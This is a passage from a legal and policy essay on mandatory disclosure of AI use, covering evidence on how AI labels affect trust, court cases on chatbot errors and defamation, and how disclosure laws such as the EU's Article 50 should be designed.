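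The penalty also seems to depend on whether people believe they are seeing a mixture of human and AI work. In one study, people saw identical Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans, with some attributed to AI. The attribution lowered trust only when people believed the profiles were a mixture. Partial compliance with a disclosure duty could therefore be the worst outcome for honest firms, since people would still see a mixture and take unlabelled AI work for human work. Full compliance wouldn't remove the penalty as long as some people still work without AI, but it would stop firms from getting credit for human work by not disclosing their AI use.

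Exceptions to a disclosure duty also leave some AI-generated items unlabelled, such as a news summary that an editor has checked. Readers are right to trust that summary more than a labelled one if the editor did check it. But a newspaper gets the same trust if it omits the label without checking the summary.

### Prejudice or information

In much of the evidence, the penalty for disclosure looks like prejudice, because the researchers changed only the label. Luo and colleagues attribute the penalty to customers' perceptions, since the chatbots sold as well as proficient employees when customers weren't told they were chatbots. Leysen and colleagues compare the AI-use statement to an author's name, which many conferences hide so that reviewers judge only the work. They point out that nobody should mark a paper down because a master's student collected the data. They suggest that conferences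 could require the statement without showing it to an AI reviewer.

However, readers outside an experiment don't know that the two versions are equally good. Often they can't check the work, so its origin is reasonable evidence of how likely it is to contain mistakes. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a survey in which 38% of American desk workers said they had received "workslop", careless AI output, and estimated that they spent 3.4 hours a month dealing with it. Someone with that experience has good reason to read the next AI-written report more warily.

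People may also value things that the experiments don't measure. Luo and colleagues counted purchases, which is what the company wanted, but a customer who cut short a machine's sales call about a financial product may have avoided a purchase she would have regretted. A student may want her professor to read her essay even if software would give it the same mark.

If the penalty reflects sensible caution, it should depend on what the AI did and whether anyone checked its work. The evidence is mixed. The AI reviewers didn't penalise help with writing, and Akpinar's readers liked AI editing. Leysen and colleagues cite research suggesting that the label "AI-generated" hurts mainly when people take it to mean full automation. But Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even when people were told that AI had only proofread the work, or that a person had reviewed it. That may be prejudice, or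 people may doubt a reassurance that is so easy to write. If doubt is the reason, proof of a review should reduce the penalty more than a statement does, but these experiments didn't test that.

Deception law protects even unreasoned preferences, so applying it doesn't require deciding whether the penalty for disclosure is fair. A firm that says an honest notice would cost it most of its sales is admitting that its use of AI is material. If its customers also wrongly believe they are dealing with a person, the size of that loss is a reason to require the notice, even on the view that silence is wrong only when it misleads.

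## Who bears the loss once AI use is disclosed

Disclosing AI use can reduce customers' trust in a firm, but it can also give the firm a defence when a customer loses money through a chatbot's mistake. A notice lowers trust only if customers read it, but it may help the firm in court even if they didn't. Firms therefore benefit most from a notice that a judge will accept and most customers will miss, such as a line in the terms of service.

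### The charge that disclosure protects the firm

The best-known attack on disclosure laws, *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, predates chatbots like ChatGPT. The law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider reviewed American laws that require firms to inform borrowers, patients and shoppers, and concluded that such laws mostly fail, partly because notices pile up. They describe a fictional man, Chris, who reads every notice he meets in a day, from the warning on his toaster's cord to a news site's terms of service, and has no time left for his newspaper.

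They also argue that a notice may leave customers who don't read it worse off than no notice at all. American courts can refuse to enforce a contract term that is unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair, but they usually also look for something unfair in how the firm got the customer's agreement, such as a hidden term. If the customer signed the form that the law required, the firm can say that it hid nothing. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also suspect that legislators who have required a notice regard the problem as solved and don't go on to regulate the practice itself.

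Simple information sometimes works. Hygiene grades in the windows of Los Angeles restaurants seem to have influenced diners and led restaurants to clean up. The notice "You are chatting with an AI system" is just as simple, but it doesn't show how often the system is wrong, so it doesn't put similar pressure on a shop to correct its errors.

A reviewer in The Regulatory Review accuses the pair of overreaching and ignoring many cases where mandatory disclosure seems to work. Lauren Willis makes a more useful objection in the same publication, in *Is Mandatory Disclosure Helping Consumers?* (2015). She thinks the deeper problem is that the law lets firms use disclosure to bind consumers to terms they would not ordinarily expect. If she is right, lawmakers can keep the notices and change the legal effect courts give them.

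### Advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest

Disclosure may also change how the person who discloses behaves. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with 147 students, some acting as advisers and the rest as estimators. Estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins after seeing each for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more for closer guesses. Advisers, who could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30, gave the estimators written advice.

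In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. The researchers told estimators in one of those two groups about this conflict, in large bold type directly under the advice. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
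| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest inflated their advice by another $4 when the estimator knew about the conflict. Estimators who were warned trusted the advice less, and the gap between the suggestion and their guess grew from $5.17 to $7.64. That increase of about $2.50 did not make up for the extra $4, and their errors grew significantly. Their lower earnings and the advisers' higher ones narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

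Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for how much they expect people to discount their advice, or they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further experiments on both.

Students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice brought their average guess almost exactly to the true value, even though individual guesses were further off. Cain's doctoral thesis, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes a second experiment that avoids this problem. In it, 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000. Those with an undisclosed conflict of interest suggested $236,137, and those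 who had to write out their conflict by hand suggested $255,394. Cain reports that disclosure had similar effects on earnings.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, discuss three studies by other researchers who found that disclosure helps. Koch and Schmidt found less biased advice when advisers could build a reputation and estimators got feedback. Church and Kuang found the same when estimators could punish bad advice, and Sah found it when professional norms put clients first. Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made it unrealistically clear who was lying. In Church and Kuang's experiment, for example, an adviser who gave bad advice was certain to be penalized if the estimator asked for it. Outside the lab, a doctor with a consulting fee can usually say, often sincerely, that she thought the drug was right for the patient.

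Even so, if Church and Kuang are right that disclosure improves conduct when the person it warns can impose a penalty, an AI notice that also frees the firm from liability removes the penalty that made disclosure useful.

None of these experiments involved AI, and a chatbot presumably has no guilt for a warning to relieve. A firm's managers are the people most likely to relax. It is reasonable to worry that they might spend less on correcting a chatbot once its window displays "AI can make mistakes", but these experiments didn't test that.

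### How a notice can remove liability

A notice can move a loss from the firm to the customer in four ways. It can end a deception, change the terms of a contract, support a defence that the customer consented or accepted a risk, or satisfy a statute.

The most direct effect of disclosure is to end a deception. A clinic that puts "AI wrote this message and no doctor has read it" above the text no longer implies that a doctor read it, so a patient who skips the line and stays at home has probably lost her deception claim. Under the FTC's test, a sentence in the clinic's privacy policy would not have the same effect. The agency's 2026 proposal on hidden objectives also treats adequate disclosure as a cure for deception. But a malpractice claim depends on how carefully the clinic treated the patient, which the notice doesn't change.

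A notice can also start the time limit for filing a lawsuit, as the mention of PxDx in a refusal letter did for two of Randall Rentsch's claims against Cigna.

How much legal protection a firm gains by complying with a statute depends on what legislators wrote. Utah's exemption for systems that identify themselves does not excuse a wrong answer. The federal law on cigarette warning labels gave firms much more protection. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that it barred smokers from suing under state law on the ground that later advertising should have carried clearer warnings. Smokers could still sue over deliberate lies and broken promises. An AI notice law could have the same effect if it made the official wording a substitute for other duties to warn.

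### If the plan documents let software decide

Rewriting a contract can protect a firm more than any warning. The surviving claims of Gene Lokken's estate and the other UnitedHealth members depend on a sentence in their plan documents that says clinical staff and physicians make the decisions. Those claims would have lost that basis if the documents had instead said, "We may use software, including AI, to decide whether we will cover your care."

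The claim for breach of contract and the members' argument that they overpaid for their cover would both disappear, because the insurer would have done what it said. Members couldn't easily rely on the implied duty of good faith instead, since courts generally use it to give effect to what the parties agreed, not to contradict it. A member could still argue that the insurer had abused its power, for example by setting the software to refuse everyone after 17 days. But that comes close to asking whether the insurer's method was reasonable, and Judge Tunheim held that Medicare already regulates that question. The new wording would not revive the five claims he dismissed for that reason.

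A member could still appeal the refusal and get the care paid for if Medicare covers it. A federal regulation (42 CFR 422.566) would also still require a doctor or another suitably expert health professional to review any refusal based on medical necessity before a Medicare Advantage plan issues it. An insurer can't opt out of that rule in its plan documents, so it couldn't lawfully act on the new sentence in every case. But she would have to rely on Medicare's regulators and appeals bodies to enforce the rule. She could no longer bring the lawsuit, so she couldn't use it to make the insurer hand over its doctors' performance reviews and disciplinary records.

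The rewriting would apply only to later plan years, so it couldn't defeat a claim about care in 2022. To escape the promise, the insurer would also have to admit that software may decide claims. If it added "We use AI in handling claims" and left the old sentence in place, members could still rely on the old promise. Judge Drozd's refusal to let Cigna read "medical director" as covering a push of a button suggests that they might win. Some members might leave if they noticed the admission, though most wouldn't notice. Members can enforce the old sentence, and would be bound by the new one, whether or not they read it.

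A Californian protected by SB 1120 would lose much less, because that law applies whatever the plan says. If a right to human review exists only in a contract, the firm can end it whenever it wants.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Warnings about errors work differently, because the firm doesn't deny making the statement. It argues that the customer shouldn't have relied on it.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that said they could not. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, and the airline later refused to apply the reduced fare.

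In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, tribunal member Christopher Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents or representatives said, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and said it had not explained why customers should check one part of the site against another.

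An identity notice would have made no difference, since neither side thought that Moffatt had been talking to an employee. A warning about errors might have, because Moffatt had to show that relying on the chatbot was reasonable. Air Canada also relied on its tariff, which contains its contract terms, but never produced the relevant part, so Rivers held that it had not proved a contractual defence. The airline would have had a stronger case if it had produced the tariff and the chat had told customers to check fares before booking. The decision, which binds no court, therefore shows that a firm is responsible for what its chatbot says when it has given no effective warning, but leaves open how much a warning would change.

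### The radio host and the warnings

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. OpenAI had warned its users that ChatGPT could make mistakes, and Walters lost in May 2025.

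The judge ruled against Walters for three independent reasons, quoted at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as stating "actual facts". Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault under either the negligence standard or the stricter standard for public figures. He had also conceded that he suffered no actual damages.

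The warnings supported the first reason, because Riehl had seen repeated disclaimers and knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. According to AEI, ChatGPT had also told him that it couldn't open the link he provided and had no information about the period when the complaint was filed. He knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. The warnings also helped OpenAI on fault, because the judge counted them among the company's efforts to avoid harm.

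Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* describes how OpenAI also pointed to contract terms that make users "responsible" for their outputs and presented ChatGPT as a private drafting tool.

Moffatt believed the chatbot and lost money, while Riehl didn't believe ChatGPT and Walters lost nothing. Those differences alone could explain why Moffatt's claim succeeded and Walters's failed. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, thinks the outcome in Walters is hard to dispute on those facts, but expects the reasoning to become harder to sustain as people come to trust AI more. Goldman thinks the case was so weak that it offers limited lessons, though he adds that if disclaimers alone are enough to defeat such claims, lawsuits like this one have no future.

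The case also differs from Moffatt's in who received the warning. Moffatt was the customer, but Walters had not asked ChatGPT anything, and OpenAI's disclaimers were addressed to someone else. The disclaimers still counted against him because defamation depends on what the reader understood. A contract normally binds only the people who made it, so a warning can protect a firm against claims by people who never agreed to its terms of service.

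The legal assumption that a warned reader doesn't take a statement as fact is also weaker than it sounds. Clark and Lewandowsky's deepfake experiment suggests that some of the damage to a reputation may remain even when people believe the warning.

### Newer defamation cases

By contrast, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, held Google directly liable on 28 May for a false statement in one of its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The overview had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams under shifting names, according to Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* The court held that the overviews are Google's own content and not mere search results, so the company couldn't use the EU's protections for hosts and search engines. According to ASIS, the court also held that a notice telling users to verify the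 information did not protect Google, which will appeal. The order is an interim injunction, and Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) treats it, with a Berlin decision a few days later, as part of an emerging debate.

American courts have not yet decided how much a warning protects against liability when readers believe the falsehood. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counted the eighth and ninth American defamation suits over AI output in June. In an earlier suit, Wolf River Electric says that customers cancelled contracts after a false AI Overview, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*. If that is true, some readers believed the overview, and Wolf River has the kind of loss that Walters lacked.

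In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robert Starbuck's suit against Google go ahead. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI tools invented sexual assault accusations and a criminal record. In the Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Adams noted that Google relies on an accuracy disclaimer, but Starbuck's complaint did not discuss one, and she decided the motion on other points. Claims Journal (2026) reports that she put off the novel questions about AI.

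Starbuck's case could test whether a general warning still protects a firm that knows about a particular error. Although "AI can make mistakes" fairly describes an error that nobody has noticed, it is a poor excuse for repeating one that the victim has reported several times. Starbuck says he complained publicly in December 2023 and that Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements he is suing over came after those letters.

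### Calls that an AI company can hear

Some claims are based entirely on a missing notice. Eliza Taylor phoned a Domino's in California and gave her name, address and credit card details to an automated voice that thanked her for calling Domino's. The voice belonged to ConverseNow, whose AI takes phone orders for restaurants. She alleges that nobody told her ConverseNow was on the line, and that its assistants introduce themselves by name as employees of the store.

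California law forbids outsiders from listening in on a call, and anyone from recording a confidential call, without the consent of everyone taking part. A party to a call can't eavesdrop on it, so in *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2025), ConverseNow argued that it was only a tool of Domino's, like a tape recorder. Judge Susan Illston rejected this argument because the company can use the calls for its own purposes, and allegedly does, to improve its products. ConverseNow also argued that there is no privacy interest in pizza toppings, but the judge thought that card details could make a call confidential. She let the case proceed without deciding whether the allegations are true.

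Another judge in the same district had reached a similar result in *Ambriz v. Google*, about a customer service tool that Verizon, Hulu and other companies use. Ravia and Hammer (2025) report in *Google May Be Unlawfully Eavesdropping with AI, According to Federal Court* that the judge found Google's technical ability to access calls without everyone's consent may amount to unlawful wiretapping. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) warns providers that this ability may be enough for a suit to proceed, whether or not they use the calls.

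Opening the call with "ConverseNow's AI is taking this call, and ConverseNow records calls to improve its products" might have prevented Taylor's suit. If she had stayed on the line, ConverseNow could have argued that she consented. "You are speaking to an AI assistant" would probably not have been enough, since she could still have thought that only Domino's was listening. A company could therefore satisfy the EU's chatbot rule and still lack consent in California.

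Here a notice makes the conduct lawful. Supporters of consent want this, provided the caller has a real choice. Someone ordering a pizza can hang up and use the website, but a policyholder whose insurer has only one telephone line can't refuse without giving up the call.

### Laws that add liability

Supporters of disclosure duties can reply that the laws also let people bring claims against firms, as California's SB 243 does for injured users. In the EU, failing to disclose AI use in a sales chat may count as a misleading omission, and since 2022 the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has required member states to give consumers remedies for unfair practices, including compensation.

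Under recital 137 of the AI Act, meeting the Act's transparency duties doesn't indicate that a system or its output is lawful, and the European Commission's guidelines repeat the point. For example, a shop that tells customers they are talking to AI must still follow EU consumer law on refunds.

This is a good answer to the fear that Article 50 will become a general defence, but it leaves two gaps. These laws mostly punish firms for failing to give notice, so a firm that gives it has met the duty however poor its chatbot's answers are. A label can also be part of the reason a court finds nothing unlawful. In Georgia, the warnings helped persuade the judge that OpenAI had not made a defamatory statement.

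### Losses a notice should not excuse

It is fair to shift a loss onto someone who was told about AI use if they could have used that information to protect themselves. A professional developer who knows that a coding assistant makes mistakes can test the code before using it. A design client who learns that a studio drafts with AI can hire another studio, and has little reason to complain if she stays.

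Bodily injury is different, and some laws already treat it that way. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a form in which a patient released a hospital from liability for negligence. Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 stops traders from using contract terms or notices to exclude liability for death or injury caused by their negligence, and a person doesn't accept a risk merely by knowing about such a notice. The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product and doesn't let suppliers contract out of liability to an injured person. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, but not purely financial losses like Moffatt's. A clinic that warns patients that no doctor has read a message should still be responsible for telling a seriously ill patient to stay at home, because she went to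 the clinic unable to judge the result herself.

A notice also shouldn't excuse harm to people who had no chance to act on it. A label telling readers that AI wrote a news summary does little to help a councillor whom the summary falsely accuses of taking a bribe. If most readers disbelieve the summary, that is a reason to award him lower damages, but the newspaper should still have to correct it.

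Firms should also be responsible for what their AI systems say about the firms' terms. In an invented example, a shop's chatbot handles 100,000 chats a year and gives 200 wrong answers about refunds, each costing a customer €50, for a total of €10,000. Testing the chatbot against the refund policy would cost the shop €5,000 and prevent 150 of these errors, saving customers €7,500. If the shop has to pay for the errors, it gains €2,500 by testing. If a warning puts the loss on customers, testing costs the shop €5,000 and saves it nothing. Customers could check the policy themselves, but at two minutes per chat that would take about 3,300 hours, worth about €50,000 at €15 an hour. The shop can prevent most of the loss for far less because it wrote the policy.

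The insurer's notice is the weakest reason of all to shift a loss onto the person who received it. A policyholder who reads "Software may decide claims" learns how the insurer may reach its decision, but she has already paid for cover and usually can't change insurer in the middle of an illness. If the software wrongly refuses her care, the insurer should provide what the policy covers and compensate her for any harm the delay caused, however clearly it warned her.

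## How a disclosure duty should be designed

If a law required only "disclosure of AI use," a clinic could comply either by writing "No doctor has read this" above a message or by mentioning AI in its privacy policy. Legislators who want the first kind of disclosure have to answer seven questions, and evidence can answer only some of them.

| Choice | Main options | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
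| Trigger | Always; only where silence misleads; unless a person reviewed the output | Mostly values |
| Content | Identity, authorship, review, intent, who answers for errors, how to reach a person | Mostly evidence about which facts people lack and would use |
| Moment and place | Once or repeatedly; beside the text, one click away or in the terms | Evidence |
| Whom the duty binds | The maker of the system, the firm that uses it, or both | Mostly evidence about who knows the facts |
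| Proof | The firm's word, written records or outside tests | Evidence about evasion, and values about monitoring staff |
| Sanctions | Fines, private claims or an order to redo the work | Both |
| Effect on liability | A full defence, one factor among several, or none | Mostly values |

### The trigger

Maine requires a notice only where people might otherwise be misled, New York requires one from every AI companion, and the EU exempts published text that an editor has reviewed and someone takes responsibility for. California's AB 1609 applies Maine's approach to customer service. As the bill stood in June, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), it would require disclosure when a reasonable person would otherwise take a chatbot for a human. It would also bar large companies from ever representing that a chatbot is human.

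Requiring disclosure only when customers would otherwise be deceived avoids unnecessary notices, and in the United States it is easier to defend constitutionally. But the regulator has to find out what customers believe, and the rule protects them less as they learn to expect AI. A rule without exceptions makes compliance easy to check, but it produces so many notices that people may stop reading them. Exempting output that a person has reviewed rewards firms that pay reviewers, though nobody outside the firm can see whether the exemption applies.

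Evidence can narrow this dispute. If 40% of a helpdesk's customers mistake its chatbot for a person, people who object only to deception and people who believe in a right to be told will both want a notice. If only 1% make that mistake, just the second group will want one. Whether the helpdesk should still notify the 99% who already know is a question of values.

Readers may not accept the exemption for reviewed text. In *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (Prajod, 2026), 24 of 34 news readers wanted the government to regulate AI disclosure in news. The sample is small, though, and readers who want regulation may not want a label on text that an editor has checked.

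### What a notice should contain

A notice that covers everything is hard to read and can lower trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, the one-line notice on lightly edited articles said an AI tool had been used to "add an extra layer to the editing process". The detailed notice listed what the AI had done, confirmed that a journalist had reviewed and approved the text, and gave an address for reporting errors. Only the detailed notice lowered trust, yet about two-thirds of participants preferred it. The researchers changed all these items together, so the experiment can't show which one lowered readers' trust in the newspaper. According to Prajod, readers valued some individual items, such as knowing that a human was involved.

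Prajod worries that long notices will mainly serve the newspaper, which can show that it disclosed everything while readers scroll past. Participants proposed several alternatives:

- a short notice with an "i" button that opens the details
- highlighting the steps that involved AI
- one policy for the whole newspaper
- a bar showing what percentage of the work AI did
- a stamp for responsible use, like an organic food label
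- a "No AI used" label

The button is the most promising of these designs, provided the most important fact is visible without clicking. A patient who has to click to learn that no doctor read her message usually won't find out. The percentage bar may mislead, since a summary can be 5% AI and have its one false sentence in that 5%. A "No AI used" label would end the confusion over what a missing label means, but anyone can print one, and its accuracy is hard to check.

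Readers may take "AI-generated" to mean that no human was involved, so Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026), in *More Human or More AI?*, favour showing what people did as well as what the AI did. The first draft of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to labelling AI content, tried to do part of this by sorting content according to how AI had contributed. Miotto and Helberger, two Dutch researchers who commented on the draft, praised the idea. The final Code offers separate optional icons for content that AI generated entirely and content that it modified, but neither icon shows whether anyone checked the result.

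General wording also seems to do little. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, an experiment with 2,610 participants, a plain AI notice made no significant difference to any measure of how people saw the chatbot. A warning that the chatbot might simply agree with them made people slightly less likely to want to use it again (by 0.15 standard deviations).

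Miotto and Helberger want officials to test icons and wording on users before adopting them. They also want "quality" labels that describe the safeguards behind a text, which might reduce trust in honest publishers less than a warning does. But these labels are only as reliable as the inspection of those safeguards, and publishers with weak checks would want them most.

The choice of test matters because the wording people trust most may not be the one that helps them. Suppose researchers show half the participants a correct simulated reply from a clinic, and the other half a reply that contradicts an attached leaflet.

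| Notice | Would ring the clinic about the correct reply | Would ring about the wrong reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| "AI may have helped with this message" | 20% | 20% |
| "No doctor has read this. Check it against the leaflet or ring us." | 14% | 45% |

The vague notice makes people nervous without helping them tell a good reply from a bad one. The specific notice prompts more calls about the wrong reply and few unnecessary calls. Yet the specific notice could easily rank last in a survey of trust or satisfaction.

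The notice should include a way to reach a person whenever someone may need to dispute what the AI told her. This lets her act on the notice, and a right like the one in AB 1609 is of little use to a customer who doesn't know where to ask.

### Political advertising as a model for intent

Telling people what the campaign chatbot was instructed to do halved its influence, while telling them it was an AI had almost no effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that regulators look to political advertising for a way to require such disclosures. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. It already makes advertisers disclose who is trying to persuade people and how, though it doesn't govern AI chatbots.

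The regulation requires two layers of disclosure. A label on the advertisement identifies it as political, names the sponsor and shows whether the sponsor targeted particular groups. A fuller notice gives the amount spent, the source of the money and the targeting method. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on how to implement ‘transparency and targeting’* (2025) describes this notice as a click away. Firms must keep the records for seven years, and the most serious breaches can cost them 6% of annual income or turnover. The rules apply to advertisements shown in the EU wherever the sponsor is based, as the law firm Osborne Clarke (2025) explains. Outsiders can get data through public advertisement libraries and access requests, which the media law researcher Max van Drunen describes. Researchers can use this data to compare what sponsors disclose with what they do.

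For the shop's helpdesk, the first layer might read, "This AI works for the shop. It has instructions to offer store credit before a refund." The second layer would contain the refund policy, the relevant instructions and the date they last changed. The shop would also file each version of the instructions so that an inspector could compare them with records of real chats. These checks would address a weakness that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge in their own proposal, that a notice about purpose depends on the firm reporting honestly. They want such disclosures to be binding and auditable.

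The political advertising model needs changes before it fits commerce. Political advertisements are a limited class, whereas every shop uses its chatbot for some aim, and people would learn to ignore a notice that merely said the chatbot was there to sell. A sensible trigger for disclosure would be an instruction that works against what the user asked for, or one the user wouldn't expect, such as favouring sponsored books. Chatbot output is also harder to store in a public library than a fixed advertisement, because a chatbot writes something new for each person. A firm could also train an aim into a chatbot without writing it in any instruction, so inspectors would have to test behaviour, for example by asking the chatbot for a refund 200 times and counting how often it mentions store credit first.

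This kind of disclosure can also hurt honest persuaders. In the campaign experiment, people who saw the instructions judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. A health ministry that used a chatbot to answer doubts about vaccines would presumably face some of the same reaction. The political advertising rules had a larger side effect. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU before the rules applied in full, and blamed the rules, so campaigns lost a cheap way to reach voters.

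### Moment and place

Article 50 requires a notice to be clear and distinguishable, but doesn't prescribe its wording. In its guidelines, the European Commission rejects several common substitutes when a firm relies on them alone to identify a chatbot.

| Not enough alone | What is wrong with it | A notice that would do better |
|---|---|---|
| A clause in the terms and conditions | Few users read it | A label next to the box where the customer types |
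| Metadata or an invisible watermark | Only software can detect it | A label that people can see |
| "Your assistant" | It could mean a person | "You are interacting with an AI system" |
| "Services on this website use AI" | It doesn't show which replies come from AI | A notice in the chat itself |
| "This system uses LLMs" | It names a technology that many people don't know | Plain words saying that the other party is artificial |
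| A tone at the start of a call | Callers have to know what it means | A spoken sentence |

Firms may use any of these in addition to a proper notice. The Commission also expects wording that children can understand if they are likely to use the system.

The notice is due at the first interaction with each person. Each item of published content needs its own label, and a label at the start of a video may not be enough if viewers are likely to join halfway through.

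The Commission expects reminders as well as the opening notice where the risks are greater, including in long conversations with vulnerable people, in conversations with companion chatbots, and in chats about health, insurance, legal matters, money or complaints. It sets no interval, whereas New York sets one of three hours. Researchers fear that reminders will distress people in some of these contexts, so a rule should not fix the interval until there is more evidence.

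The list of risky contexts is long enough to create another problem. The Commission warns of "banner blindness", where people who see the same notice everywhere stop noticing it. It asks firms to keep notices proportionate, but a single firm can't easily solve the problem because its customers also see other firms' notices. This counts against requiring notices for uses that affect nobody.

A reminder prompted by the conversation avoids much of this. Under the guidelines, a system must identify itself when someone asks or when the conversation suggests they are confused. The widow who thanks "Emma" for being patient seems confused, and a sentence telling her then that Emma is an AI would be harder to overlook than a banner.

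The guidelines are less demanding about who answers for errors. A publisher that omits the AI label should publish the name or function of whoever holds editorial responsibility, with contact details, in a place that is easy to find. The Commission accepts a website's terms and conditions for this, but rejects them for the AI notice because people often don't read them. A councillor falsely accused in an AI summary would probably search hard enough to find the name, but a reader who noticed a wrong date would be more likely to use a link beside the article than to search the terms and conditions.

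### The maker or the user of the system

The EU makes the provider responsible for the chatbot notice, and the deployer, the organisation using the system, responsible for labels on published text. This assigns each duty to the party able to carry it out, since a provider can build in a notice but can't know whether a newspaper's editor read a summary or a clinic's doctor read a draft.

DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means* (2026) describes deciding who is responsible for marking content as one of the biggest challenges when a model maker, a host, a platform, an integrator and a client are all involved. The Commission says that a company remains a deployer if contractors use AI on its behalf and under its control. But a company that commissions an advertisement and lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI isn't a deployer. A client can therefore avoid the duty by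 leaving that decision to the agency, although the agency still has to label any deepfake it makes. Platforms that only pass on other people's content have no duty under Article 50, and Miotto and Helberger point out that labels may get lost when people repost an item elsewhere.

California puts the duty on the business that serves the customer, and under AB 1609 only if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. The customer can then hold a company she knows accountable, but that statute doesn't cover a small shop with a misleading chatbot. Binding both the business and its AI vendor would close more gaps. The vendor would build a notice that the business can't switch off, and the business would answer for everything that only it can know, including whether a person reviewed the output. This would duplicate some work and lead to disputes over who violated which duty.

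### Proof

Outsiders can sometimes detect undisclosed AI use, but they can rarely tell whether a person reviewed the text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran a detector on 186,000 articles from 1,500 newspapers and flagged about 9% as partly or fully AI-generated. Of 200 flagged articles that the researchers checked by hand, 94% came from publishers that disclosed nothing. Detectors make mistakes, and even a perfect one could not show who broke a rule like the EU's, which lets a publisher omit the label if an editor checked the text.

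Watermarks have the same limit, and they miss short texts. The Code calls for providers to mark AI text so that software can recognise it, but exempts passages under 200 tokens, or about 150 words, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* (2026). A few AI-written sentences above a report on a town council, or a clinic's reply about cholesterol, would usually be shorter than that.

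Inspectors therefore need records from inside the firm. Publishers that sign the Code and rely on the exemption for reviewed text must document how review works, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026. Organisations that haven't signed must show that their own measures are adequate, and can expect more requests for information. Munch (2026) notes in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that media companies may rely on their existing editorial procedures. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but does little about careless review at a newspaper whose written procedures look good.

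Logs can also record how often each reviewer overruled the software, though employees may reasonably object to this much surveillance. Planted errors would show more than any log. An insurer, for example, could mix flawed test claims in with real ones.

*Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of AI content on social media, draws on a theory of signals that helps explain why naming a responsible person matters. A self-declared AI label is reliable only if others enforce honesty, whereas "costly signals" demand enough of the sender to deter liars. A doctor who signs "I read this message" and could lose his licence for lying is sending something closer to a costly signal, while nobody risks anything if the same sentence is signed by "the clinic team".

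### Sanctions and liability

Fines work badly on small firms that nobody inspects. Take the invented design studio that loses €10,000 a year by disclosing its AI use and €40,000 if someone exposes its silence. Suppose a rule like Article 50 covered its drafts and it had a turnover of €500,000. The EU's cap for small firms would limit its fine to 3% of turnover, or €15,000. Silence would then be cheaper unless the chance of exposure exceeded

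10,000 ÷ (40,000 + 15,000) ≈ 18%.

For firms of that size, funding inspections would do more than raising the maximum fine for large companies. Letting customers sue would mean many more people checking for violations, but it would also invite claims over missing notices that harmed no one.

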